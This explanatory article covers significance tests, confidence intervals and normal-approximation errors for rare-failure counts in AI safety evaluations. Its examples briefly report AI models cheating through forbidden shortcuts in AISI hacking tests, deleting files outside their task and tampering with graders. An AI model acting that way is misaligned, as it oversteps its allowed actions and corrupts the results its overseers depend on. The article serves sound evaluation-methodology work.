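# Significance thresholds for rare failures in AI safety evaluations

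## Failure counts and what a significance test asks of them

Safety evaluations of AI models often look for rare failures, such as a coding agent deleting files outside its task or a model tampering with the program that grades it. The evaluator gives the model a task many times, scores each attempt as a failure or no failure, and counts the failures. If the evaluator repeated this with the same model, the count would probably differ by one or two just by chance, which is a lot when the count is only five. Evaluators use a significance test to decide whether a count is further from an expected figure than chance would plausibly explain.

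Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model fails more than 1% of the time, and makes 200 runs, where each run is one attempt at a task. The 1% is the baseline rate, written p0. At that rate, the expected count is 2 failures in 200 runs. The evaluator observes 5. The observed rate of 2.5% is two and a half times the baseline, but the excess is only three failures.

### How often luck alone gives five

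Suppose that every run fails with the same probability p and that no run's outcome affects another's (runs that share prompts often break this second assumption). A sequence of n runs with failures in k particular places and nowhere else then has probability p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). There are n!/(k!(n−k)!) ways to choose the k places, all equally probable, so

P(k failures in n runs) = n!/(k!(n−k)!) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k).

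The number of failures in n independent runs, each with failure probability p, follows a binomial distribution. If each run is scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its score has mean p and variance p(1−p). The means add, and so do the variances because the runs are independent, so the count has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1−p)). With 200 runs and a 1% failure rate, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is √1.98, or about 1.41.

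When n is large and p is small, a simpler formula does nearly as well. The Poisson distribution needs only the expected count, λ = np:

P(k failures) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The binomial probability of no failures is (1−λ/n)^n, which approaches the Poisson probability, e^(−λ), as the number of runs n grows and the expected count λ stays fixed. The Poisson variance is λ and the binomial variance is λ(1−p), so the two agree closely only when the failure rate p is near zero. *The Poisson Distribution*, a chapter of university course notes, compares the two distributions at an expected count of 1. The probability of no events is 0.3677 for 1,000 runs at 0.1%, 0.3675 for 500 runs at 0.2%, and 0.3679 under the Poisson formula. For rare failures, the probabilities depend almost entirely on the expected count. Testing 200 runs at 1% and 20,000 runs at 0.01% poses practically the same statistical problem,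 because the expected count is 2 in both cases.

If the true failure rate is 1%, 200 runs give these probabilities:

| Failures, k | Binomial probability of exactly k | Poisson probability of exactly k | Binomial probability of k or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.134 | 0.135 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.866 |
| 2 | 0.272 | 0.271 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.142 |
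| 5 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The distribution is lopsided, since a count here can fall at most 2 below its mean but can rise far above it. A standard-deviation test misestimates the probabilities in both tails because it divides the gap between the observed and expected counts by the standard deviation, then looks up the result on the normal curve, which is symmetric.

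Some failures are far rarer than 1%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs for one fine-tuned model. At that rate, the expected number of failures in 200 runs is 0.016, and about 98% of 200-run evaluations would contain no failures.

### The terms of the test

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that the model's true failure rate is 1%. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For 5 failures, the p-value is 0.052, shown in the last column of the table.

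That calculation depends on more assumptions than the 1% failure rate. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests all of its underlying assumptions at once, including the assumption that nobody chose to report this result because its p-value was small. A p-value of 0.001 might mean that the model fails more than 1% of the time, but it might equally mean that the runs were not independent, or that the evaluator tried twelve ways of counting failures and kept the most striking result.

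The significance level, α, is the highest false-alarm probability a test is meant to allow, by convention usually 0.05. The evaluator chooses α before the runs, while the p-value is calculated from the data. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) recount the different origins of the two numbers in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of evidence in a particular case. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule that would limit errors over many repetitions, and α belongs to that rule. Current practice combines the two by computing a p-value and calling the result significant if it does not exceed α. By that convention, 5 failures in 200 runs just miss significance at 0.05, but one more failure makes the result significant, with a p-value of 0.016, well below the threshold.

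The p-value of 0.052 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts extreme results in only one direction, here 5 or more failures. A two-tailed test also counts surprisingly low results. A common way to calculate its p-value is to double the one-tailed figure, which gives 0.10. Greenland and colleagues reject the rule that tests should always be two-tailed, because a one-tailed p-value is appropriate when the question is whether a rate exceeds some value.

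Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size. The lowest cut-off that keeps the false-alarm probability under 0.05 is 6 or more failures. With that cut-off, the test detects an increase to a 3% failure rate, three times the baseline, in 56% of evaluations. It detects an increase to 2% in 21% of evaluations, so an evaluation of this size will usually miss a doubling of the failure rate.

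A 95% confidence interval contains the rates that a two-tailed test at the 0.05 level would not reject. For 5 failures in 200 runs, the exact binomial interval runs from 0.8% to 5.7%. Over many valid uses, intervals made this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but this is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. The interval includes the 1% baseline, which is consistent with the verdict "not significant". It also includes 5%, so that verdict does not rule out a failure rate five times the baseline.

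### Why the p-value is not the probability that the model is safe

The calculation behind 0.052 assumes that the model's failure rate is 1%, so the result does not mean there is a 5% chance that the rate is only 1%. *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose*, which the American Statistical Association issued in 2016, explicitly rejects interpreting a p value as the probability that the tested assumption is true.

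An invented example shows how far a p-value can be from the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose that every model fails either 1% or 3% of the time. The probability of exactly 5 failures in 200 runs is 0.036 for a 1% model and 0.162 for a 3% model. If the two kinds are equally common, about 18% of the models that produce 5 failures are 1% models. If nine in ten models are 1% models, the share is 66%. The p-value for the hypothesis of a 1% failure rate is 0.052 in both cases. To get from a count to the probability of a hypothesis, the evaluator needs an estimate of how probable the hypothesis was beforehand, which a significance test doesn't include.

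Whether a model with a 1% failure rate is safe also depends on how harmful the failure is, which a p-value doesn't measure. A 1% rate may be acceptable for formatting errors but intolerable for sabotage.

People with statistical training also make this mistake. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results, with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of methodology. They found misunderstandings in every group, and one of the common ones was reading the p-value as the probability of a hypothesis.

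### Three different questions about one count

An evaluator holding 5 failures in 200 runs could be asking any of the following.

- Does this model's failure rate differ from a fixed baseline? One count is uncertain and the baseline is simply a number. The p-value of 0.052 answers this question and no other.
- Do two models differ? Now both sides are counts and luck affects both. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) accordingly bases the comparison on the standard errors of both scores.
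- How high could the rate still be? This needs no baseline at all. The answer is an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence: about 5.2% here, at 95% confidence.

The same 5 failures that are "not significantly above baseline" are also compatible with a rate five times the baseline, so the phrase does not set a limit on how high the rate could be, though it is easily read that way. A result with no failures can be misread in the same way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how well a benchmark of 520 prompts with no harmful output distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. That result is 0.77 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all, so the result is only weak evidence about which of the two rates the model has.

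### Where the baseline comes from

The evaluator needs a source for the 1% comparison rate. Kaur notes that laboratories compare their results with earlier versions of a model or with established thresholds. A third source is a control condition, in which the evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks with one feature removed, such as a line in the prompt that might provoke the failure.

A threshold set as a requirement has no sampling error, since somebody chose it, but it can reverse what the test assumes. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a work on testing AI systems, the aim of a test is to prove that the actual failure probability is at most p0. The test then starts from the assumption that the model fails too often, and the developer must overturn it with data. Failing to find a significant excess over 1% does not prove that the failure probability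 is at most 1%. Even zero failures in 200 runs would not be enough, because a model that fails exactly 1% of the time still produces no failures in 13% of such evaluations.

A baseline taken from an earlier model or a control condition is an estimate with its own error. Suppose the 1% came from an earlier model that failed twice in 200 runs. The 95% interval for that model's rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which easily includes the new model's 2.5%. If both models truly fail 1% of the time, the difference between their counts has a standard deviation of about 2.0, compared with 1.4 for a single count measured against a fixed baseline. A gap of three failures is therefore much less surprising when the baseline is estimated. Treating an estimated baseline as exact makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and this mistake is easy to make because "1%" is written the same way whether it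 is estimated or fixed.

### How a published evaluation reports its counts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counts how often models cheat in its tests of hacking skill. In each test, the model must find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated computer environment, within stated rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an out-of-scope or forbidden action. A language model monitor reads the full record of each run and labels whether the tested model cheated at any point, so a run with several attempts to cheat counts once. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

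According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 475 runs for each model, so 7.8% corresponds to 37 runs. These failures are not rare, but they show why a reader needs the number of runs as well as the count of failures. With both, a reader can calculate a 95% interval for GPT-5.4 of roughly 11% to 18%, if the runs were independent. AISI's text names no baseline rate and reports no significance test, so readers have to compare the models themselves.

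Other published results are harder to use because their denominators do not always count runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits one reported outcome per developer, choosing results at or near zero. OpenAI's figure concerned repeated runs on a single task. Anthropic's denominator counted tasks, with the model given 30 attempts at each and credited with the task if any attempt succeeded. Google's Gemini report used a similar convention, with 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge's difficulty. An event with a 1% chance per attempt has a 26% chance of occurring at least once in 30 independent attempts, so a rate per task and a rate per run can differ greatly for the same model.

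The audit also notes that a reported "0%" without a denominator or a rounding convention does not establish that the count was zero. Two failures in 475 runs is 0.4%, which rounds to 0% in a table of whole percentages.

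## The standard-deviation test and its errors when few failures are expected

A common shortcut for judging 5 failures against an expected 2 is to ask how many standard deviations lie between them. For k failures in n runs and a baseline rate p0, the standard-deviation test computes

z = (k − np0) / √(np0(1−p0)).

The denominator of z is the standard deviation of the count at the baseline rate. For 5 failures in 200 runs against a baseline of 1%, z = (5 − 2)/√1.98 = 2.13. Using rates instead of counts gives the same result, (0.025 − 0.01)/0.00704 = 2.13.

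Some evaluators call a result significant if z is at least some fixed threshold, usually two or three. Others use the normal curve to convert z to a p-value. For z = 2.13, the one-tailed p-value is 0.017. The exact binomial probability of 5 or more failures is 0.052, so the normal approximation makes this result look about three times rarer than it is. At a significance level of 0.05, the result is significant under the normal approximation but not under the exact calculation.

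### Where two and three come from

The normal curve is the symmetric bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) states that the total of many independent quantities with the same distribution and a finite variance follows this curve more closely as their number grows. A failure count is a total of n scores, each 0 or 1, so the curve seems to apply.

In a normal distribution, 2.3% of results lie two or more standard deviations above the mean and 0.135% lie three or more above it. Including results equally far below the mean doubles these figures to about 4.6% and 0.27%.

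The threshold of two standard deviations is a rounded version of Fisher's 5% convention. In a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, counting both tails. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) points out that Fisher offered the 5% level as a convenience and claimed no principle for it. An evaluator who tests only whether failures are too frequent, and chooses two standard deviations to get a 5% level, is actually using a 2.3% level, because the one-tailed 5% threshold is 1.645 standard deviations.

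Three standard deviations is just a stricter whole-number threshold. A normally distributed result exceeds its mean by that much with probability 1 in 741. Particle physicists often accept three standard deviations as "evidence" for a process that their theory already predicts, but they require five for a discovery.

### Why particle physicists ask for five

Five standard deviations correspond to a one-tailed probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 3.5 million. Grosso and colleagues trace the five-standard-deviation threshold to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. Physicists at the time searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone produces a four-standard-deviation bump about once in 32,000 tries. It should therefore have produced more than a hundred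 bumps a year at three standard deviations, several a year at four, and one about every 35 years at five.

People are also bad at judging by eye whether a bump in a histogram is significant. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

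A second reason for the high threshold is measurement error. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives the example of a measurement whose main uncertainty comes from the apparatus. If the physicists have underestimated that uncertainty by a factor of two, an apparent four-standard-deviation effect is really a two-standard-deviation effect. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a signal near 750 GeV that appeared in two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, at 3.9 standard deviations in ATLAS and 3.4 in CMS. The signal disappeared with more data.

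The choice of threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A false discovery can redirect a whole field, whereas a particle wrongly ruled out will probably turn up in later data. Physicists therefore require five standard deviations to announce a particle, but only 95% confidence, or 1.645 standard deviations, to rule one out.

Even within physics, the five-standard-deviation rule has critics. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) calls it "far too blunt a tool" and proposes different levels for different kinds of experiment. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) says some physicists apply it without knowing its original purpose, including when they have already corrected for the number of places they looked.

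None of this gives an evaluator with one failure count and one baseline a reason to require five standard deviations. The evaluator is making one comparison, not searching 100,000 histograms, and missing a real failure may well be worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm might lead to another thousand runs, while a missed failure would still be in the model when it is released.

The physicists' order of calculation is more useful to borrow. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* describes it for the bump searches of the 1960s. Physicists first calculated the Poisson probability of a bump at least as large as the one they saw, then converted that probability into standard deviations, so their "sigma" was a unit for p-values. By that method, 5 failures in 200 runs has a p-value of 0.052, or 1.63 sigma. The standard-deviation test instead divides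 the excess failures by the standard deviation first, which gives 2.13 sigma, and then uses the normal curve to find a p-value.

The discrepancy gets worse further into the tail. An evaluation needs 10 failures to be at least five standard deviations above an expected count of 2. The exact probability of 10 or more failures at the baseline rate is about 1 in 25,000, or 3.9 sigma in the physicists' sense, while the normal approximation gives at most 1 in 3.5 million. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* reports that statisticians tease physicists that nobody knows any probability distribution accurately so far into its tails. A binomial count with independent runs is an exception because anyone can compute its tail exactly as a sum, but the standard-deviation test uses the normal approximation instead.

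### Two standard deviations to choose from

The formula for z above calculates the standard deviation from the baseline rate, p0. Many analyses instead estimate it from the data, replacing p0 in the denominator with the observed rate. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), which argues against relying on the central limit theorem in small evaluations of language models, gives the general one-sample test in this second form.

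For 5 failures in 200 runs, the standard deviation estimated from the observed failure rate is √(200 × 0.025 × 0.975), or 2.21, compared with 1.41 from the baseline rate. The same gap of three failures now gives z = 1.36 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.087. The result passes the two-standard-deviation threshold with the baseline standard deviation but falls well short with the estimated one. The exact p-value of 0.052 is between the p-values from these two versions of the test. Readers of a report that gives only "2.1 standard deviations" or "1.4 standard deviations" also need to know which rate was used to calculate the standard deviation.

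The baseline's standard deviation is the better choice in principle, because a p-value is a probability calculated on the assumption that the baseline is true. Estimating the standard deviation from the data also makes the test less likely to detect an increase in failures, because each extra failure increases the estimate, which is the test's denominator. If 2 failures are expected in 200 runs, the evaluator must observe 8 to reach two estimated standard deviations above the expected count, but only 5 to reach two baseline standard deviations.

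| Standard deviation used | Failures needed for z of at least 2 | Probability if the true rate is 1% | Probability if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the baseline | 5 | 5.2% | 72% |
| Estimated from the data | 8 | 0.1% | 25% |

Under the normal curve, the false-alarm probability in both rows should be 2.3%, but the first rule's actual probability is more than twice that. The second rule gives almost no false alarms, but it misses three out of four models whose failure rate has tripled.

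When there are fewer failures than expected, the test with the estimated standard deviation errs in the other direction and overstates significance. Suppose an evaluator makes 400 runs against a 1% baseline and sees 1 failure where 4 were expected. The estimated standard deviation is 1.0, so the count appears to lie three standard deviations low, which has a probability of 1 in 741 under the normal curve. In fact, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time produces 1 failure or none in 9% of such evaluations. With the baseline's standard deviation, z is only −1.5.

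The estimated version of the test cannot be used when no failures are observed. The observed rate is 0, so the estimated standard deviation is also 0, and the formula divides by zero. Treating the result as an infinitely large z would mean rejecting every baseline above zero, whether there were ten runs or ten thousand. But a model with a 1% failure rate completes ten runs without a failure 90% of the time.

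For these reasons, z from here on means the version that uses the baseline's standard deviation. This version is more defensible, but it is still wrong when the expected count is small.

### Why the normal curve fits badly

Part of the trouble is skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. For one run with failure probability p, the average cubed deviation works out as p(1−p)(1−2p). These add up over independent runs, just as variances do, so the skewness of a failure count is

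np(1−p)(1−2p) / (np(1−p))^(3/2) = (1−2p) / √(np(1−p)).

A normal curve has a skewness of 0. The number of failures in 200 runs at a 1% failure rate has a skewness of 0.98/1.41, or 0.70. The positive sign means that the long tail is on the high side, which is the side an evaluator worries about. When the failure rate p is small, skewness is close to 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so it shrinks slowly as runs are added. Reducing it to 0.1 at a 1% failure rate takes about 9,700 runs.

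A large number of runs does not by itself justify using the normal curve when failures are very rare. The central limit theorem assumes that the failure rate p stays fixed as the number of runs n grows, so the expected number of failures grows without limit. An evaluation of 20,000 runs at a failure rate of 0.01% has an expected count of only 2, and the skewness of that count is 0.71, about the same as for 200 runs at 1%.

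The test also errs because failures come in whole numbers. With an expected count of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, each additional failure raises z by 0.71, so the only possible values above expectation are 0.71, 1.42, 2.13, 2.84 and so on. The normal curve is continuous, and its area beyond 2.13, the z for 5 failures, leaves out much of the probability of exactly 5 failures. That probability is 0.036, more than twice the 0.017 that the normal approximation gives for 5 or more failures.

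An evaluator can roughly estimate how much each problem contributes to the error. Starting the normal area at 4.5 instead of 5, to include the whole of the count of 5, raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.038, about three fifths of the way to the exact 0.052. Most of the remaining gap comes from skewness, since the real upper tail is fatter than the normal one.

### How often the thresholds raise false alarms

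The next table gives the actual false-alarm rate of the rule "at least two standard deviations above expectation" for five expected failure counts. This rate is the probability that the observed count meets the threshold when the true failure rate equals the baseline, calculated from the Poisson distribution. At a 1% baseline, an expected count of 0.5 corresponds to 50 runs, and an expected count of 10 corresponds to 1,000 runs.

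| Expected count | Failures needed for 2 standard deviations | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures needed for 3 standard deviations | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.0% | 3 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 8.0% | 4 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 5.3% | 7 | 0.45% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 12 | 0.55% |
| 10 | 17 | 2.7% | 20 | 0.35% |
| Normal curve | – | 2.3% | – | 0.135% |

Every rate in the table is higher than the normal curve predicts. If a laboratory tests 100 behaviours, each with an expected count of 1 and each at its baseline rate, the normal curve predicts about two false alarms at two standard deviations, but the laboratory will get about eight.

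Moving from two standard deviations to three lowers the false-alarm rate, but the actual rate then exceeds the nominal rate by a larger factor. At an expected count of 1, the three-standard-deviation rule gives a false alarm in 1.9% of evaluations, 14 times the nominal 0.135%. An evaluator who chooses three for caution in this case gets a test slightly stricter than two standard deviations should provide. Even at an expected count of 100, the false-alarm rate is about 0.23%.

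The standard-deviation test is badly wrong for very rare failures. The fine-tuned model mentioned earlier, with 8 failures in 100,000 runs, has an expected count of 0.016 in an evaluation of 200 runs. A single failure would then be nearly eight standard deviations above expectation. Under a normal distribution, a result that extreme would practically never occur, but at this failure rate it occurs in 1.6% of evaluations.

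The rates in the table do not fall smoothly, because the number of failures needed must be a whole number. At a 1% baseline with 210 runs, 5 failures give z = 2.01, and the rule of two has a false-alarm rate of 6.1%. With 211 runs, 5 failures give z = 1.9996, so the rule requires 6, and the false-alarm rate drops to 2.0%. The wording of the rule can have the same effect. At an expected count of 1, 3 failures are exactly two standard deviations above expectation, so the false-alarm rate is 8.0% if the rule says "at least two" and 1.9% if it says "more than two".

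### Counts below expectation

An evaluator may also want to show that failures have become rarer, for instance after a developer retrains a model to stop it deleting files. Here the standard-deviation test makes the opposite mistake, because the count has to fall too far before it qualifies as surprising.

The failure count can't go below zero, so the number of runs limits how many standard deviations below expectation a result can fall. At k = 0, the formula gives z = −√(np0/(1−p0)). Zero failures is therefore at least two standard deviations below expectation only if n is at least 4(1−p0)/p0, which is 396 runs at a 1% baseline. Three standard deviations requires at least 9(1−p0)/p0, or 891 runs at the same baseline.

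With 200 runs, zero failures gives z = −1.42, so even a fix that eliminated the failure completely could not reach the threshold. This is reasonable, since a model that still fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of showing no failures in 200 runs. Here the evaluation has too few runs, and a better test would not help.

With more runs, the test itself becomes too strict. It takes 891 runs for zero failures to fall three standard deviations below the expected count. The exact probability of a clean evaluation at the baseline rate is then 0.013%, but the normal approximation gives 0.135%, about ten times higher. An exact calculation reaches 0.135% at 658 runs, so an evaluator who requires three standard deviations makes 233 more runs to get a z that understates the evidence. The difference is small at two standard deviations, where the test requires 396 runs and the exact calculation 377.

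The same imbalance appears when the count can be low without being zero. At an expected count of 10, the two-standard-deviation test flags 3 failures or fewer as a low result. This happens in 1.0% of evaluations at the baseline rate, compared with 2.7% for high results. At an expected count of 5, the rates are 0.7% for low results and 3.2% for high ones. Together these make 3.9%, close to the 4.6% expected under a normal curve. Someone who checked only that total would conclude that the test was working, even though it raises too many alarms about models getting worse and misses evidence of models getting better.

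### Two usual repairs

A common textbook rule is to use the normal approximation only when the expected number of failures, np, and the expected number of successes, n(1−p), are both at least 5. When failures are rare, meeting the first condition guarantees the second. The rule therefore requires at least 500 runs at a 1% baseline and 62,500 at the rate of 8 in 100,000.

In the table of false-alarm rates, an expected count of exactly 5 gives a rate of 3.2% at two standard deviations. The nominal rate is 2.3%, and many evaluators could accept the difference. At three standard deviations the rate is 0.55%, four times the nominal rate. The rule is therefore passable for a high-side threshold of two standard deviations and poor for a threshold of three. It doesn't help on the low side, where zero is the only count that reaches two standard deviations and no count reaches three.

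Evaluators can also easily apply the rule to the wrong number. An evaluator who sees 5 failures in 200 runs may multiply the number of runs by the observed rate, get 5, and conclude that the normal curve is acceptable. The rule applies to the count the baseline predicts, which is 2. Using the observed count adds a further error, because the normal curve then passes the check exactly when the count happens to be high.

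The second fix is the continuity correction, which moves the observed count half a unit towards the expected count before dividing by the standard deviation. In the earlier example, it moved the count from 5 to 4.5 and raised the p-value to 0.038. The table below shows the correction applied to several results from 200 runs at a 1% baseline.

| Result | Exact probability | Normal curve | Normal curve with correction |
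|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.134 | 0.078 | 0.143 |
| 5 or more | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 6 or more | 0.016 | 0.0022 | 0.0064 |
| 7 or more | 0.0043 | 0.00019 | 0.00069 |

The correction works well for zero failures, which is close to the middle of this distribution, but it quickly becomes less accurate at higher counts. For 7 or more failures, the corrected figure is still six times too small. The correction accounts for counts being whole numbers but not for the distribution's skewness, which causes the largest errors far from the mean.

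The correction works better for the two-standard-deviation rule than those p-values suggest. With an expected count of 2, the corrected rule requires 6 failures instead of 5, and its false-alarm rate is 1.6%. Across the five expected counts in the earlier table, its false-alarm rate is between 1.4% and 3.2%, which is close enough for rough work. The corrected three-standard-deviation rule has false-alarm rates from about 0.18% to 0.45%, always above the nominal 0.135%.

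The continuity correction made sense when people calculated tests by hand. One line of code can now add the binomial probabilities of 0 to 4 failures and subtract the total from 1, which gives the probability of 5 or more failures without either problem.

### Where normal-theory error bars work

There is still a good case for using the normal curve with benchmark scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind the Anthropic article cited earlier, notes that developers usually publish these scores with no indication of uncertainty, and proposes treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. The score then estimates the average over the whole pool, and its standard error comes from the central limit theorem. For answers marked right or wrong, with an average score s̄ over n questions, the standard error is √(s̄(1−s̄)/n), and a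 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Miller's main formula assumes that scores have finite variance and that the questions are numerous and drawn independently (the paper has a separate formula for related questions). He considers bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, unnecessary in ordinary cases. His main formula needs only the score and the number of questions, so a reader can add error bars to somebody else's published result.

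*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, implements clustered standard errors and power calculations of the kind Miller describes. Its documentation paper stresses that every routine is decades old. The paper also reanalyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard are not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For benchmarks of that kind, normal-theory error bars are much better than none.

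Miller's illustrations all have scores far from 0% and 100%. The smallest is an invented result on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, where one model scores 83.6%, which means about 27 wrong answers. His suggestion that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions also comes from a problem unlike rare failures. He calculates that, under some reasonable assumptions about the scores, it takes 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two models 80% of the time at a 5% significance level. That difference is modest for a coding score, but it would raise a 1% failure rate to 4%.

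Miller's formula works for some safety results. The UK AI Security Institute's count of 67 cheating runs in 475 has an estimated skewness of only 0.09, and the formula gives an interval of 11.0% to 17.2%, close to what an exact method gives. At a 50% baseline, where skewness is zero, the two-standard-deviation rule has a false-alarm rate of about 2.0% with 200 runs. Safety evaluators can reasonably use normal-theory error bars for behaviour this common.

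With 5 failures in 200 runs, the formula gives an interval of 0.3% to 4.7%, while the exact interval is 0.8% to 5.7%. Both ends of the normal interval are too low, so it understates how bad the model could be. With 2 failures in 200 runs, it runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, and a failure rate cannot be negative. The 95% interval dips below zero whenever an evaluation of 14 or more runs has between one and three failures. An author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against symmetric error bars that imply negative error rates. It also recommends labelling a bar "2-sigma" rather than as a 96% confidence interval when nobody has verified that the errors are normally distributed. That is sensible, because "2-sigma" describes only how the bar was calculated, not how often such intervals contain the true rate.

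### Testing the intervals by simulation

Bowyer and colleagues tested that claim by measuring coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate over many repeats of the evaluation.

In their experiment on independent questions, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They then computed intervals by several methods at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Because they knew the true rates, they could check whether each interval contained the true rate.

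The normal-theory intervals contained the true rate less often than their nominal level at every evaluation size, and the shortfall was largest in the smallest evaluations. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. These intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate too rarely, which is unsurprising at the extremes because resampling an evaluation with no failures always gives no failures. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval did well even in small evaluations, while the exact Clopper-Pearson interval tended to be too wide.

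Bowyer and colleagues also show the problem in real results. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some normal-theory intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width because the model had answered every question correctly or every one incorrectly.

Bowyer and colleagues call the poor coverage "fairly catastrophic". That seems strong for 92.5% instead of 95%, and a defender of Miller could reply that missing the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5% is tolerable in a benchmark score. Bowyer and colleagues consider this kind of objection and accept that normal-theory methods usually suffice when their assumptions hold. But they argue that better intervals are just as easy to compute and do no worse in large evaluations, so there is little reason to take the risk.

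The 92.5% figure greatly overstates coverage for rare failures because it is an average over success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only about one in fifty of those rates lies within 1 percentage point of either end. Bowyer and colleagues also tried fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, so the lowest fixed failure rate they tested was 5%. Coverage at low failure rates is easy to calculate from the binomial distribution by adding up the probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains the true rate.

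| Runs | True failure rate | Expected count | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 86.5% |
| 500 | 1% | 5 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 93% |

With 100 runs at a failure rate of 1%, more than a third of the intervals miss the true rate. Nearly all of these misses come from evaluations with no failures, where the interval is the single point 0% and the evaluator would report a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. In the row for 500 runs, the expected count of 5 failures satisfies the textbook rule, but the interval still misses 13% of the time instead of 5%.

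Bowyer and colleagues advise in their paper's title against using the central limit theorem with fewer than "a few hundred" data points. They explain that they chose such loose wording because no single number of questions separates evaluations where the theorem works from those where it fails, and that it is hard to know in advance whether a given number is large enough. This is easier than they suggest for a test against a fixed baseline, because the evaluator already knows n and p0 and can calculate the actual false-alarm rate of any proposed threshold before making any runs.

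## Exact tests, intervals and the meaning of zero failures

The p-value of 0.052 for 5 failures in 200 runs comes from the exact binomial test, which adds binomial probabilities instead of using the normal curve. If the runs are independent and share one failure rate, an evaluator who rejects the baseline only when this p-value is at most α has at most an α probability of raising a false alarm.

The drawback is that the actual false-alarm rate is usually well below α, because failures come in whole numbers. In the running example, a test at the 0.05 level needs a cut-off of 6 failures, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1.6%.

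### From the exact test to an interval

A confidence interval contains the rates that a test would not reject. Finding those rates is called inverting the test. Inverting the exact binomial test in both directions gives the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this interval to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They define its two limits by a pair of equations. If X is the number of failures in n runs and k is the number observed, then

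- the lower limit is the rate at which P(X ≥ k) = α/2, and
- the upper limit is the rate at which P(X ≤ k) = α/2.

For 5 failures in 200 runs and α = 0.05, the limits are 0.82% and 5.74%. A model that fails 0.82% of the time produces 5 or more failures in 2.5% of evaluations, and a model that fails 5.74% of the time produces 5 or fewer in 2.5% of evaluations. Software can compute the limits directly because they are percentiles of beta distributions. The lower limit is the α/2 point of Beta(k, n−k+1), and the upper limit is the 1−α/2 point of Beta(k+1, n−k).

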